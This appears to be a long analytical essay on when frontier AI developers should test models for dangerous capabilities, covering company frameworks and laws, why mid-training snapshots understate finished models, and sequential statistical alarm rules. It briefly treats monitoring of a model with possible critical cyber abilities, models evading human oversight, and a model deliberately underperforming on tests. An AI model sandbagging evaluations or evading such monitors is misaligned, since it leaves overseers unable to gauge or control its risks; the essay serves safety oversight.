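The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical-level rule fits the timing condition better than a release gate does, provided that OpenAI recognises a Critical model early enough.

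The Astra case tested that proviso. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and from then on required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It confirmed the classification 25 days later. OpenAI therefore triggered a safeguard on the basis of a possibility, and it could respond quickly because it already had a monitoring system to extend. When that system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation used for the activity it covers.

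OpenAI took longer to put stronger containment in place. After the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and staff had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems. The company said it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. These precautions apply throughout each stage and don't restore a numerical interval between tests.

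### Google's check after post-training

Google kept its numerical testing schedule for less than nine months. The company had planned to implement version 1.0 by early 2025, but by 4 February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) had replaced it with version 2.0, in which it says only that it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", so the sixfold schedule may never have governed a full round of tests. Google kept its alert thresholds and said it might test more often, or move the thresholds, if faster progress made the buffer inadequate. It also softened its planned response. In 2024 it said it would put work on hold or add further measures if safeguards weren't ready, while in 2025 it said a response plan "may involve" a hold.

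Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, has a more specific trigger. When a post-training run ends, Google typically carries out what it calls a material capability change assessment on various snapshots or versions of the model. Staff look at general benchmark scores, the model's size and origin, and the kinds of data it handles, and they may add lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. If a later version of an already released model has meaningful new abilities or has improved materially, and the change could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, Google must carry out a full assessment before deploying that version externally.

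This is a sensible way to handle post-training progress, which has no unit of measurement, because the end of a run is easy to identify. Google also compares each version with the last one that went through a full assessment. If it compared each version only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a large one without ever triggering full testing.

One weakness is that Google decides what counts as material and has not published a numerical threshold. Another is timing, because the check comes after a run and so gives no warning during a long one. For a new frontier model, the full assessment is due only before the first external deployment, and low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt.

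Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For dangers from automated AI research or misaligned models, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Its framework provides for risk management throughout development "as appropriate", so Google may well test a model before using it in these ways, but the firm deadline for a full assessment is external release.

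### What the law requires

The EU's binding AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Requiring notice before the model meets the condition amounts to a simple forecast trigger. Developers of such models must evaluate them and assess and reduce their risks, but the Act sets no schedule for tests during training.

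The more detailed provisions are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to do a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. It can define them by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access to the model, the computation used to run it, or the tools and permissions it has. Signatories also agree to update their reports to the Commission's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

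Signatories to the Code also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also describe the safeguards each tier would need. The Code doesn't specify how far ahead of the forecast date work on those safeguards must start, so a developer could forecast the date correctly and still start too late.

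Outsiders can't easily tell which trigger points a company has chosen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is a public summary of the fuller document that the Code requires. It commits OpenAI to tests before deployment and says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", but its account of risk analysis gives no interval. Under a useful provision, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

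California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. They must review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the dangers of internal use, including a model getting around human oversight. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

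New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators have since amended it to follow California's law closely, including on risks from internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law specifies what level of ability is too dangerous or when developers must test for it.

The laws also don't make the companies' better-known policies binding. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI likewise uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for compliance and the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which in places goes further than the law. A developer could therefore weaken its voluntary policy and still comply with the law if it followed its compliance framework.

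### The triggers in current texts

| Trigger | Where it applies | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Release to outsiders | Google, OpenAI, EU Code | Tests or a full risk assessment beforehand |
| End of a post-training run | Google | A check on whether the model needs a full assessment |
| A significantly more capable or riskier model | Anthropic | A published analysis |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic, EU Code, California | A report or summary |
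| Extensive internal use | California | A review of risks and safeguards |
| Signs of Critical capability | OpenAI | Safeguards during development |
| Amount of training computation | EU and California | Legal duties for the developer |
| Expected date of a higher risk tier | EU Code | A reasoned estimate |

The companies have dropped fixed multiples of effective compute from their schedules, although a signatory of the EU Code could still choose one as a trigger point. Calendar intervals now serve mainly as deadlines for reports, which can rely on tests that are months old. Only OpenAI's Critical level directly triggers safeguards during development. The other triggers lead first to an assessment, a report or a legal duty, and the safety buffer has to cover the time this takes.

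## Why tests on unfinished models understate the finished one

Most current triggers fire near the end of training or later. Testing snapshots of the unfinished model would give more warning, but a snapshot usually scores lower than the finished model will, and the difference can be larger than the snapshot's distance from the capability threshold. The difference builds up over several stages of development, so it depends on when the developer takes the snapshot.

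The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' snapshots and training data, along with an unusually full record of these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores after each stage for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model took about 56 days to train and evaluate, including nine for post-training. Leading companies' models are much bigger, so Olmo 3's gains from stage to stage are only a rough guide to theirs.

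### The last stretch of pretraining

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. A high rate helps early on, when the weights are far from good values, but later it keeps them jumping around those values instead of settling. Developers therefore lower it towards the end. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common schedule in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that loss drops much faster during this final phase than in the rest of training, and that the phase worked best when it took up the last 10 percent of the run. On that schedule, a snapshot from day 80 of a 90-day run would have been taken before the rate began to fall, so it would have missed all of the faster improvement.

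Developers also tend to save some of their best data for this stretch, which they often call mid-training. After 5.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens each, selected to improve maths, code and question answering, and merged the results. This took about a day and a half. The model's average on a group of maths tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 and its coding average from 29.8 to 39.7, while its score on multiple-choice science questions rose only from 72.3 to 75.6. The smaller Olmo 3 model's maths average rose more, from 23.5 to 59.8.

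Most of the maths gain probably came from the data. In trial runs of the same length, the maths average was 27.5 with a mix that left out maths, code and written reasoning, and 60.8 with a mix that concentrated on them. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the learning rate, because it compares models trained on the same data with and without lowering the rate. For a model with 8 billion parameters, lowering the rate reduced the loss by as much as 0.127 but raised the average score on standard benchmarks by at most 0.8 points.

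Gains from late training may also be smaller in larger models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that late training on the practice questions from two maths benchmarks improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0 percent on one and 6.4 percent on the other. It did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model, presumably because that model could already do well without it.

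### Following instructions

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, or with the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. Ettinger and colleagues ran into the second problem when they put the special markers that separate chat turns into a small batch of mid-training data. The model began to print the markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 49 percent to zero, mainly because the software could no longer read the answers.

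The size of the understatement depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from thousands of models to estimate how well the best post-trained models score at each level of pretraining compute. Models without post-training were already close to those scores on knowledge tests, but far below them on hard maths and instruction following. Some also scored lower than other models without post-training that had used less pretraining compute, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. Comparing models before post-training can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

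*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Post-training raised its score on a broad knowledge test from 66.8 to 72.9, on the GSM8K math test from 56.6 to 86.5, and on a test of following exact instructions from 36.4 to 80.5.

A multiple-choice virology quiz might give a fair idea of what an unfinished model knows. But a test that requires the model to break into a computer network, issuing commands and reacting to the results for hours, would probably give a score near zero whatever the model had learned. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning.

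### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. After supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 66.2 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition for school students. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 70.7, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.5. A longer run then raised it to 78.1. On a test of following precise instructions, the longer run raised the score far more, from 47.6 to 68.1.

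The maths gains from reinforcement learning look modest partly because the worked examples already contained long passages of reasoning. The change was larger for the first models trained to reason this way. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure based on limited data, and the effect varies by benchmark. The estimate is consistent with GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but very different abilities.

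### Tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning

A model can improve further without any change to its weights, through better prompts, more time to reason, or scaffolding (software that organises its work and connects it to tools). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares these techniques and inexpensive fine-tuning by estimating how much more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. If it would need five times as much, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

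Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | Factual knowledge and maths |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 | Many benchmarks |
| An agent program that lets a model plan and learn from mistakes | More than 10 | Programming |
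| Generating 100 solutions and having a trained checker choose one | More than 26 | Maths |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training, though some techniques made the model much more expensive to run. The agent program multiplied the running cost by about 80.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds taken from other researchers' results on narrow tests. The same technique can also help a lot on one test and not at all on another. Training a model on human examples and preferences produced a gain above 3,900 for following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Adding the 2023 figures to today's scores would also count some gains twice, because reasoning models already learn to think step by step during training.

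Even so, later improvements can quickly use up a safety buffer. A single technique with a gain above 6 would exceed the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, at least on the tasks where it helped. Davidson and colleagues proposed a buffer for this reason.

A training stage can lower some scores. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger Olmo 3 to handle long documents, its maths average fell from 69.7 to 61.4, and its maths ability recovered only in post-training. A snapshot's score can therefore be higher than the finished model's, but it will usually be lower for the abilities that developers are trying to improve.

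### Finishing a copy early

The most direct remedy is to copy the snapshot and take the copy quickly through the missing stages while the main run continues. To mimic the last stretch of pretraining, the developer lowers the copy's learning rate to zero over a short run and then tests the copy. Meta did almost the same thing while working on Llama 3, but to see which new datasets were worth including. It took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens.

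The copy should train on the data the developer plans to use at the end of the real run, since the Olmo 3 trials suggest that the data accounts for most of the gain. The extra compute is manageable if the developer does this only a few times. Each of Olmo 3's mid-training runs used less than 2 percent as many tokens as the pretraining before it.

Yano and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate improved the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the version trained at a constant rate scored 1.1 points higher than the best alternative. A tester who plans to fine-tune the copy anyway might therefore do slightly better to skip lowering the rate and still use the new data, though a one-point difference hardly matters for an early warning.

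Quickly fine-tuning a snapshot on related tasks deals with its trouble answering questions. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples. The table shows their GSM8K scores.

| Snapshot | Raw score | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the way through main pretraining | 13.2 | 45.1 | 31.9 |
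| Two thirds of the way through | 19.4 | 50.7 | 31.3 |
| End of main pretraining | 24.4 | 60.4 | 36.0 |
| Halfway through mid-training | 64.5 | 75.7 | 11.2 |
| End of mid-training | 65.5 | 75.5 | 10.0 |

A tester who looked only at the raw score at the end of main pretraining would have seen 24.4 percent, but the model soon reached 75.5 percent. Fine-tuning revealed 36 of the missing 51 points. The other 15 depended on mid-training, so a tester would also have needed the first remedy.

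The developer can also give the snapshot the previous model's complete post-training. This comes closer to the finished product but takes longer, especially if it includes reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues tested a shortcut that needs no training at all. They subtracted the raw weights of an old model from its post-trained weights, and added the difference to the raw weights of a new model with the same structure:

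estimated finished model = new raw model + (old finished model − old raw model).

Applying Llama 3.0's post-training changes to the raw Llama 3.1 produced a model that scored 79.8 on GSM8K, not far below the real post-trained model's 86.5, and followed instructions slightly better than the real one. On harder maths it scored only 29.9, compared with 50.3 for the real one. The older post-training seems to account for much of this gap, because the raw Llama 3.0 scored 44.7 with Llama 3.1's changes but only 28.8 with its own.

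The shortcut can also make a model worse. When Lin and colleagues added the changes learned by the earliest OLMo 2 snapshot to the last one, the last snapshot's GSM8K score fell from 65.5 to 19.6. A high score from any of these remedies is good evidence of ability, but a low one may only mean that the remedy didn't work, so it makes sense to try more than one and use the highest score.

### Abilities that have not appeared yet

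A snapshot sometimes scores no better than chance, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning models on the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the more examples they used, the weaker the models in which it appeared. By measuring this shift, they could estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

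They began with snapshots of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, in its 3-billion-parameter version. With ordinary prompts, these snapshots scored close to chance on four tests: GSM8K, a broad knowledge test (MMLU), a test of common sense (CommonsenseQA) and a test of whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). The researchers fine-tuned the snapshots on different amounts of data from each test and fitted the results to

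score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the snapshot's pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, and A is how fast the score rises afterwards. E is the loss at which the ability appears, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

After fitting the constants, they reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, in which the abilities did appear.

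All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. Snell and colleagues then left out the later snapshots to test how early the method works. On the knowledge test, they could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common sense. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, these factors correspond to five to eleven months of warning across successive models. The warning within a single run would be much shorter. The method was also somewhat unstable, since one prediction on GSM8K failed while predictions from both earlier and later snapshots succeeded.

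In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, the method correctly predicted which of two versions of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data, would first show ability on the knowledge test. In another, Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because no Llama 2 model is that large.

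The method's main limitation for dangerous capabilities is that it needs examples of the task. A developer could assemble thousands of small hacking exercises, but not thousands of successful weapons projects. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning works as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Their predictions are for raw models given ordinary prompts, before any reinforcement learning. But a developer may not need to extrapolate. If a modest amount of fine-tuning makes a snapshot dangerous, anyone who steals the weights can do the same fine-tuning, so the developer already needs to secure them.

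### A correction from past models

The least expensive remedy is to test the snapshot as it is and add the gain that earlier models made from the same stage of training. Suppose a snapshot scores 35 percent on a test where the developer has set the capability threshold at 60. The finished model will cross the threshold if it gains more than 25 points. The developer finds that five earlier models gained 8, 13, 18, 22 and 29 points from the same stage.

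The average gain is 18 points, so the best single estimate for the finished model is 53 percent, which is below the threshold. The standard deviation of the gains is about 8 points. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the chance of gaining more than 25 points, enough to cross the threshold, is about 19 percent. Five models are too few to estimate the average or the standard deviation precisely, and allowing for this with Student's t-distribution raises the chance to about 24 percent. Readers given only the 53 percent estimate would not learn that the finished model has a roughly one-in-four chance of crossing the threshold.

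The earlier snapshots must come from the same stage of training. In the OLMo 2 results, fine-tuning added 36 points to a snapshot from the end of main pretraining but only 11 to one from halfway through mid-training. If a developer adds instruction-following practice to mid-training, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, part of the gain comes earlier and the developer's old corrections become wrong.

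An estimate based on past models is even further off when the developer uses a new post-training method. Suppose the developer plans to try one that, if it works, will add a further 15 points, with a standard deviation of 10. For the same snapshot score, the expected gain if the method works is 33 points, and the chance of crossing the threshold is a little over 70 percent. If the developer thinks the method is as likely to work as not, the overall chance is about 48 percent, twice the estimate based on past models. Even if the method has only a one-in-five chance of working, the overall chance is about a third.

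Gains from post-training have changed by much more than this between real models. The raw 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 averaged 53.9 on a group of maths tests, and its Olmo 3 successor averaged 61.4 on the same tests. After post-training, OLMo 2 scored 0.9 percent on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3, which was trained to reason at length, eventually scored 78.1 percent. Olmo 3's mid-training data already included some preparation for this reasoning, but a correction based on OLMo 2 would still have been almost useless for predicting Olmo 3's final score.

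### Whether a cautious correction is enough

The developer could get an early warning without an accurate forecast by assuming a large gain and accepting some false alarms. In the example, it might set the alarm so that if a snapshot scores just below it, the finished model has only a 5 percent chance of ending up above the threshold. This means allowing for a gain of 37 points instead of 18, so the alarm goes off at 23 percent, well below the snapshot's 35 percent.

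Correcting scores using older models works reasonably well when post-training changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable scores from one group of models and checked them against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of new models scoring at or below the estimated limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On hard maths, new models exceeded the limit more often than expected, and a cautious correction based on the older models would have become steadily less cautious.

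Increasing the allowance eventually makes the alarm useless. If the new method has an even chance of working, the same 5 percent standard requires an allowance of 51 points, so the alarm goes off at a score of 9 percent. Nearly every serious model might reach that score, including many that would never come close to the threshold. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a correction could be out of date before the next model is finished.

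A cautious correction is therefore good enough for deciding which snapshots deserve a closer look, but often too crude to justify an expensive safeguard by itself. When the alarm fires, the developer can finish training a copy of the snapshot, ideally with a small trial of the new method, and replace most of the assumed gain with a measured one. Suppose such copies score 5 points below the real finished model on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the copy scores 42 percent, the chance that the finished model will cross 60 percent is well under 1 percent. If the copy scores 57 percent, the chance is nearly 70 percent. A snapshot that scored 35 percent could lead to either result. Both estimates assume that the copy isn't deliberately underperforming.

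## Statistics for testing a model many times

A snapshot's score is imprecise even after a developer has corrected it. A model that scores 35 percent on 100 tasks might really be able to solve 30 or 40 percent of all such tasks. Each time a developer tests another snapshot, this noise could set off a false alarm or hide a real crossing, so the alarm rule has to account for the number of tests.

### The noise in one test

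If a model passes a fraction s of n unrelated pass-or-fail tasks, the usual measure of the noise is the standard error:

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

If a model passes half of 100 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 40 to 60 percent. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks.

Related tasks give less information than the same number of unrelated tasks, because a model that passes one is more likely to pass the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test gave only as much information as about 1,000 unrelated questions. The same can happen with 100 hacking tasks built from 20 scenarios, with five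 tasks per scenario. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The 100 tasks then give as much information as about 33 unrelated ones, and for a model that passes half of them, the standard error rises from 5 percentage points to 8.7.

Running each task several times averages out the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in which tasks the test contains. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of the variance. Giving two snapshots the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, compared with 7.1 for separate sets of tasks.

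Evaluators often get this first step wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. When standard errors are that far off, a test meant to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 24 to 43 percent, which is higher than five repeated looks would produce.

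### What repetition does

Suppose a developer's previous model solves 40 percent of a large set of hacking tasks, and the developer has set its alert threshold at 50 percent. It tests the new model five times during training. Each time, it runs 100 new tasks, pools all the results so far, and investigates if the pooled score is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below 40 percent. Suppose also that the new model's true rate stays at 40 percent throughout, which isolates the effect of repeated testing.

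One look then has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the chance of at least one false alarm as about 14 percent over five looks, 19 percent over ten and 37 percent over 100. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

The chance grows fairly slowly because each pooled score shares most of its data with the one before. If the developer judged each batch of 100 tasks separately, the chance over five looks would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. Using the same 100 tasks every time would keep it closer to 5 percent, but if those tasks happened to be unusually easy or hard, all five results would be skewed in the same direction.

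Testing for many dangers at once further raises the chance of error. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026), which is not about AI models, simulated 40 risk estimates that all lay exactly on a decision threshold. At a single look, at least one ordinary 95 percent interval wrongly excluded the threshold 18.9 percent of the time. Over 20 looks, this rose to 76.2 percent.

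Repeated testing can also hide a real danger. Suppose the new model's true pass rate has reached 50 percent, and the alarm goes off only if the model passes at least 50 tasks in a batch of 100. A single batch will fail to set off the alarm 46 percent of the time. If staff respond to every alarm by running a new batch, and accept the first batch that raises no alarm, they have a 95 percent chance of clearing the model within five batches.

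A developer may have a good reason for each rerun, such as a software bug or a task that turned out to be too easy. Replacing an over-cautious test, as Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed, is reasonable once, but the developer has to count every run and decide in advance how many it will allow. The same policy also had a rule that made testing more cautious. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, so a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each try would pass about half the time.

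### Limits for a planned number of looks

Medical statisticians faced the false-alarm problem decades ago, because researchers check a trial's results repeatedly so that they can stop early if a treatment clearly works. The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that using a 1.07 percent significance level at each of ten checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

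Let z be the distance between the pooled score and 40 percent, measured in standard errors, and let K be the planned number of looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out the two standard rules, which for look k amount to:

Pocock: raise an alarm if |z| ≥ c

O'Brien–Fleming: raise an alarm if |z| ≥ d × √(K/k)

The statistician chooses c or d so that the chance of any false alarm over all K looks is 5 percent. For five looks, c is about 2.41 and d about 2.04. Pocock's rule is equally strict at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first but almost as lenient as an ordinary single test by the last look. The table shows the pooled score, in percent, that would set off the alarm in the running example.

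| Look | Tasks so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 46.8 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| 4 | 400 | 44.8 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

Suppose the model passes 48, 49 and 47 tasks in the first three batches, so the pooled scores after each batch are 48, 48.5 and 48 percent. Pocock's rule raises the alarm at the second look, and O'Brien and Fleming's rule raises it at the third.

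Trials often use O'Brien–Fleming limits for benefits, because stopping on an early fluke would spoil the trial. But the protocol of *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs used Pocock limits for harm. At the first look, the limit was a z of 2.37 for harm and 4.33 for benefit. Pocock's rule is probably the better fit for a safeguard trigger, which is more like an alarm for harm, since waiting for stronger evidence uses up the lead time.

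Both rules assume equally spaced looks. Lan and DeMets relaxed this by treating the 5 percent as a budget. The developer chooses a function α(t) for how much of the budget it will have spent when it has run a fraction t of the planned tasks. At each look, it sets the limit so that the chance of a first false alarm there equals the amount newly spent. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* describes functions that come close to the two older rules:

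Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. After two of five equally spaced looks, t is 0.4, and the first function has spent 2.6 of the 5 percentage points, while the second has spent only 0.2.

With error spending, a developer can reschedule a look or add one, as long as the scores so far did not prompt the change. Adding a look because the last score was worrying breaks this condition. The method also needs a planned total amount of data, which a developer may not have if it keeps updating a model after release.

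### Tests with no planned end

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, needs no planned total. It compares two specific hypotheses, here that the model's true rate is 40 percent or 50 percent, by calculating how much better the second explains the results:

Λ = (0.5/0.4)^passes × (0.5/0.6)^failures.

Each pass multiplies Λ by 1.25 and each failure multiplies it by about 0.83. If the developer accepts a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, it raises the alarm when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the model when Λ falls to β/(1 − α). With both rates at 5 percent, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

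If the developer checks after every task, this test takes about 130 tasks on average when either hypothesis is true, compared with about 265 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical trials rarely adopted the method because it might never reach a decision when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. That worry seems exaggerated here, because even in the worst case, a true rate of about 45 percent, the test takes only about 210 tasks on average, though an unlucky test could run much longer.

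Newer methods, called anytime-valid, keep their false-alarm guarantee even if the tester decides when to stop after seeing the results. They rely on e-values, which measure the evidence against a default hypothesis and average at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. Λ is an e-value against the hypothesis that the model solves at most 40 percent of tasks. The next task multiplies Λ by an average of 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 1 if the model's solve rate is exactly 40 percent, and by less than 1 if the rate is lower.

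Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, explain this as a bet. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game is unlikely ever to have 20. Ville's inequality makes this exact: if the default hypothesis is true,

P(the running e-value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An alarm set at an e-value of 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however many times the developer checks the results. If the batches have 48, 49 and 47 passes, the e-value is 3.4 after the first, 17.6 after the second and 40 after the third, which sets off the alarm.

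This flexibility makes the e-value rule somewhat less sensitive. At the fifth look, it requires a pooled score of 46.4 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for Pocock's, even though it tests only for high scores. The tasks also have to be new each time, because multiplying results from the same tasks counts the same luck repeatedly. When tasks are related, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) recommends betting on whole groups of them.

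### When the model itself changes

Pooling results makes sense in a medical trial because every patient in a group gets the same drug, but a model in training changes between looks. Suppose its true rate is 40 percent at the first three looks and 50 percent at the last two. The pooled score at the fifth look will be about 44 percent, which is below both the Pocock and the O'Brien–Fleming limits, even though the model is already at the alert threshold.

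Running e-values can be even slower to detect a change. If the model solves 30 percent of the tasks at each of the first three looks, Λ falls to about a hundred-millionth. If the true rate then jumps to 50 percent, Λ typically takes more than ten further looks to reach 20. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but it is of little use if the alarm comes a year late.

Page's CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), from 1954, avoids this by forgetting evidence that nothing has changed. After each look, the developer calculates

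C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + ln(L₁/L₀)),

where L₁ is the probability of the latest result if the rate has risen and L₀ its probability if it has not. C starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a limit, h. For batches of 100 tasks and rates of 40 and 50 percent, dividing by a constant turns this into simple arithmetic:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + passes − 45).

Scores of 40, 40, 40, 50 and 50 give values of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10. With the limit at 8, the alarm goes off at the fifth look.

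Since a CUSUM can run indefinitely, statisticians describe its false-alarm rate by the average number of looks before a false alarm. If the results are independent and the true rate stays at 40 percent, this average is at least e^h. A limit of 8 passes corresponds to an h of 3.24, so the average is at least 25 looks. Calculated directly, it is about 100 looks, with about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm within the first five. If the true rate jumps to 50 percent, detection takes between two and three looks on average. Raising the limit to 12 makes false alarms several times rarer but increases the average delay to about three looks. The safety buffer must also cover this delay.

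Training usually improves a model gradually, so the assumption of no change is often wrong from the start. The developer can set the lower rate at the highest level it would tolerate, since scores below that level keep C near zero. The developer could also subtract a forecast from each snapshot's score to watch for improvement that is faster than expected.

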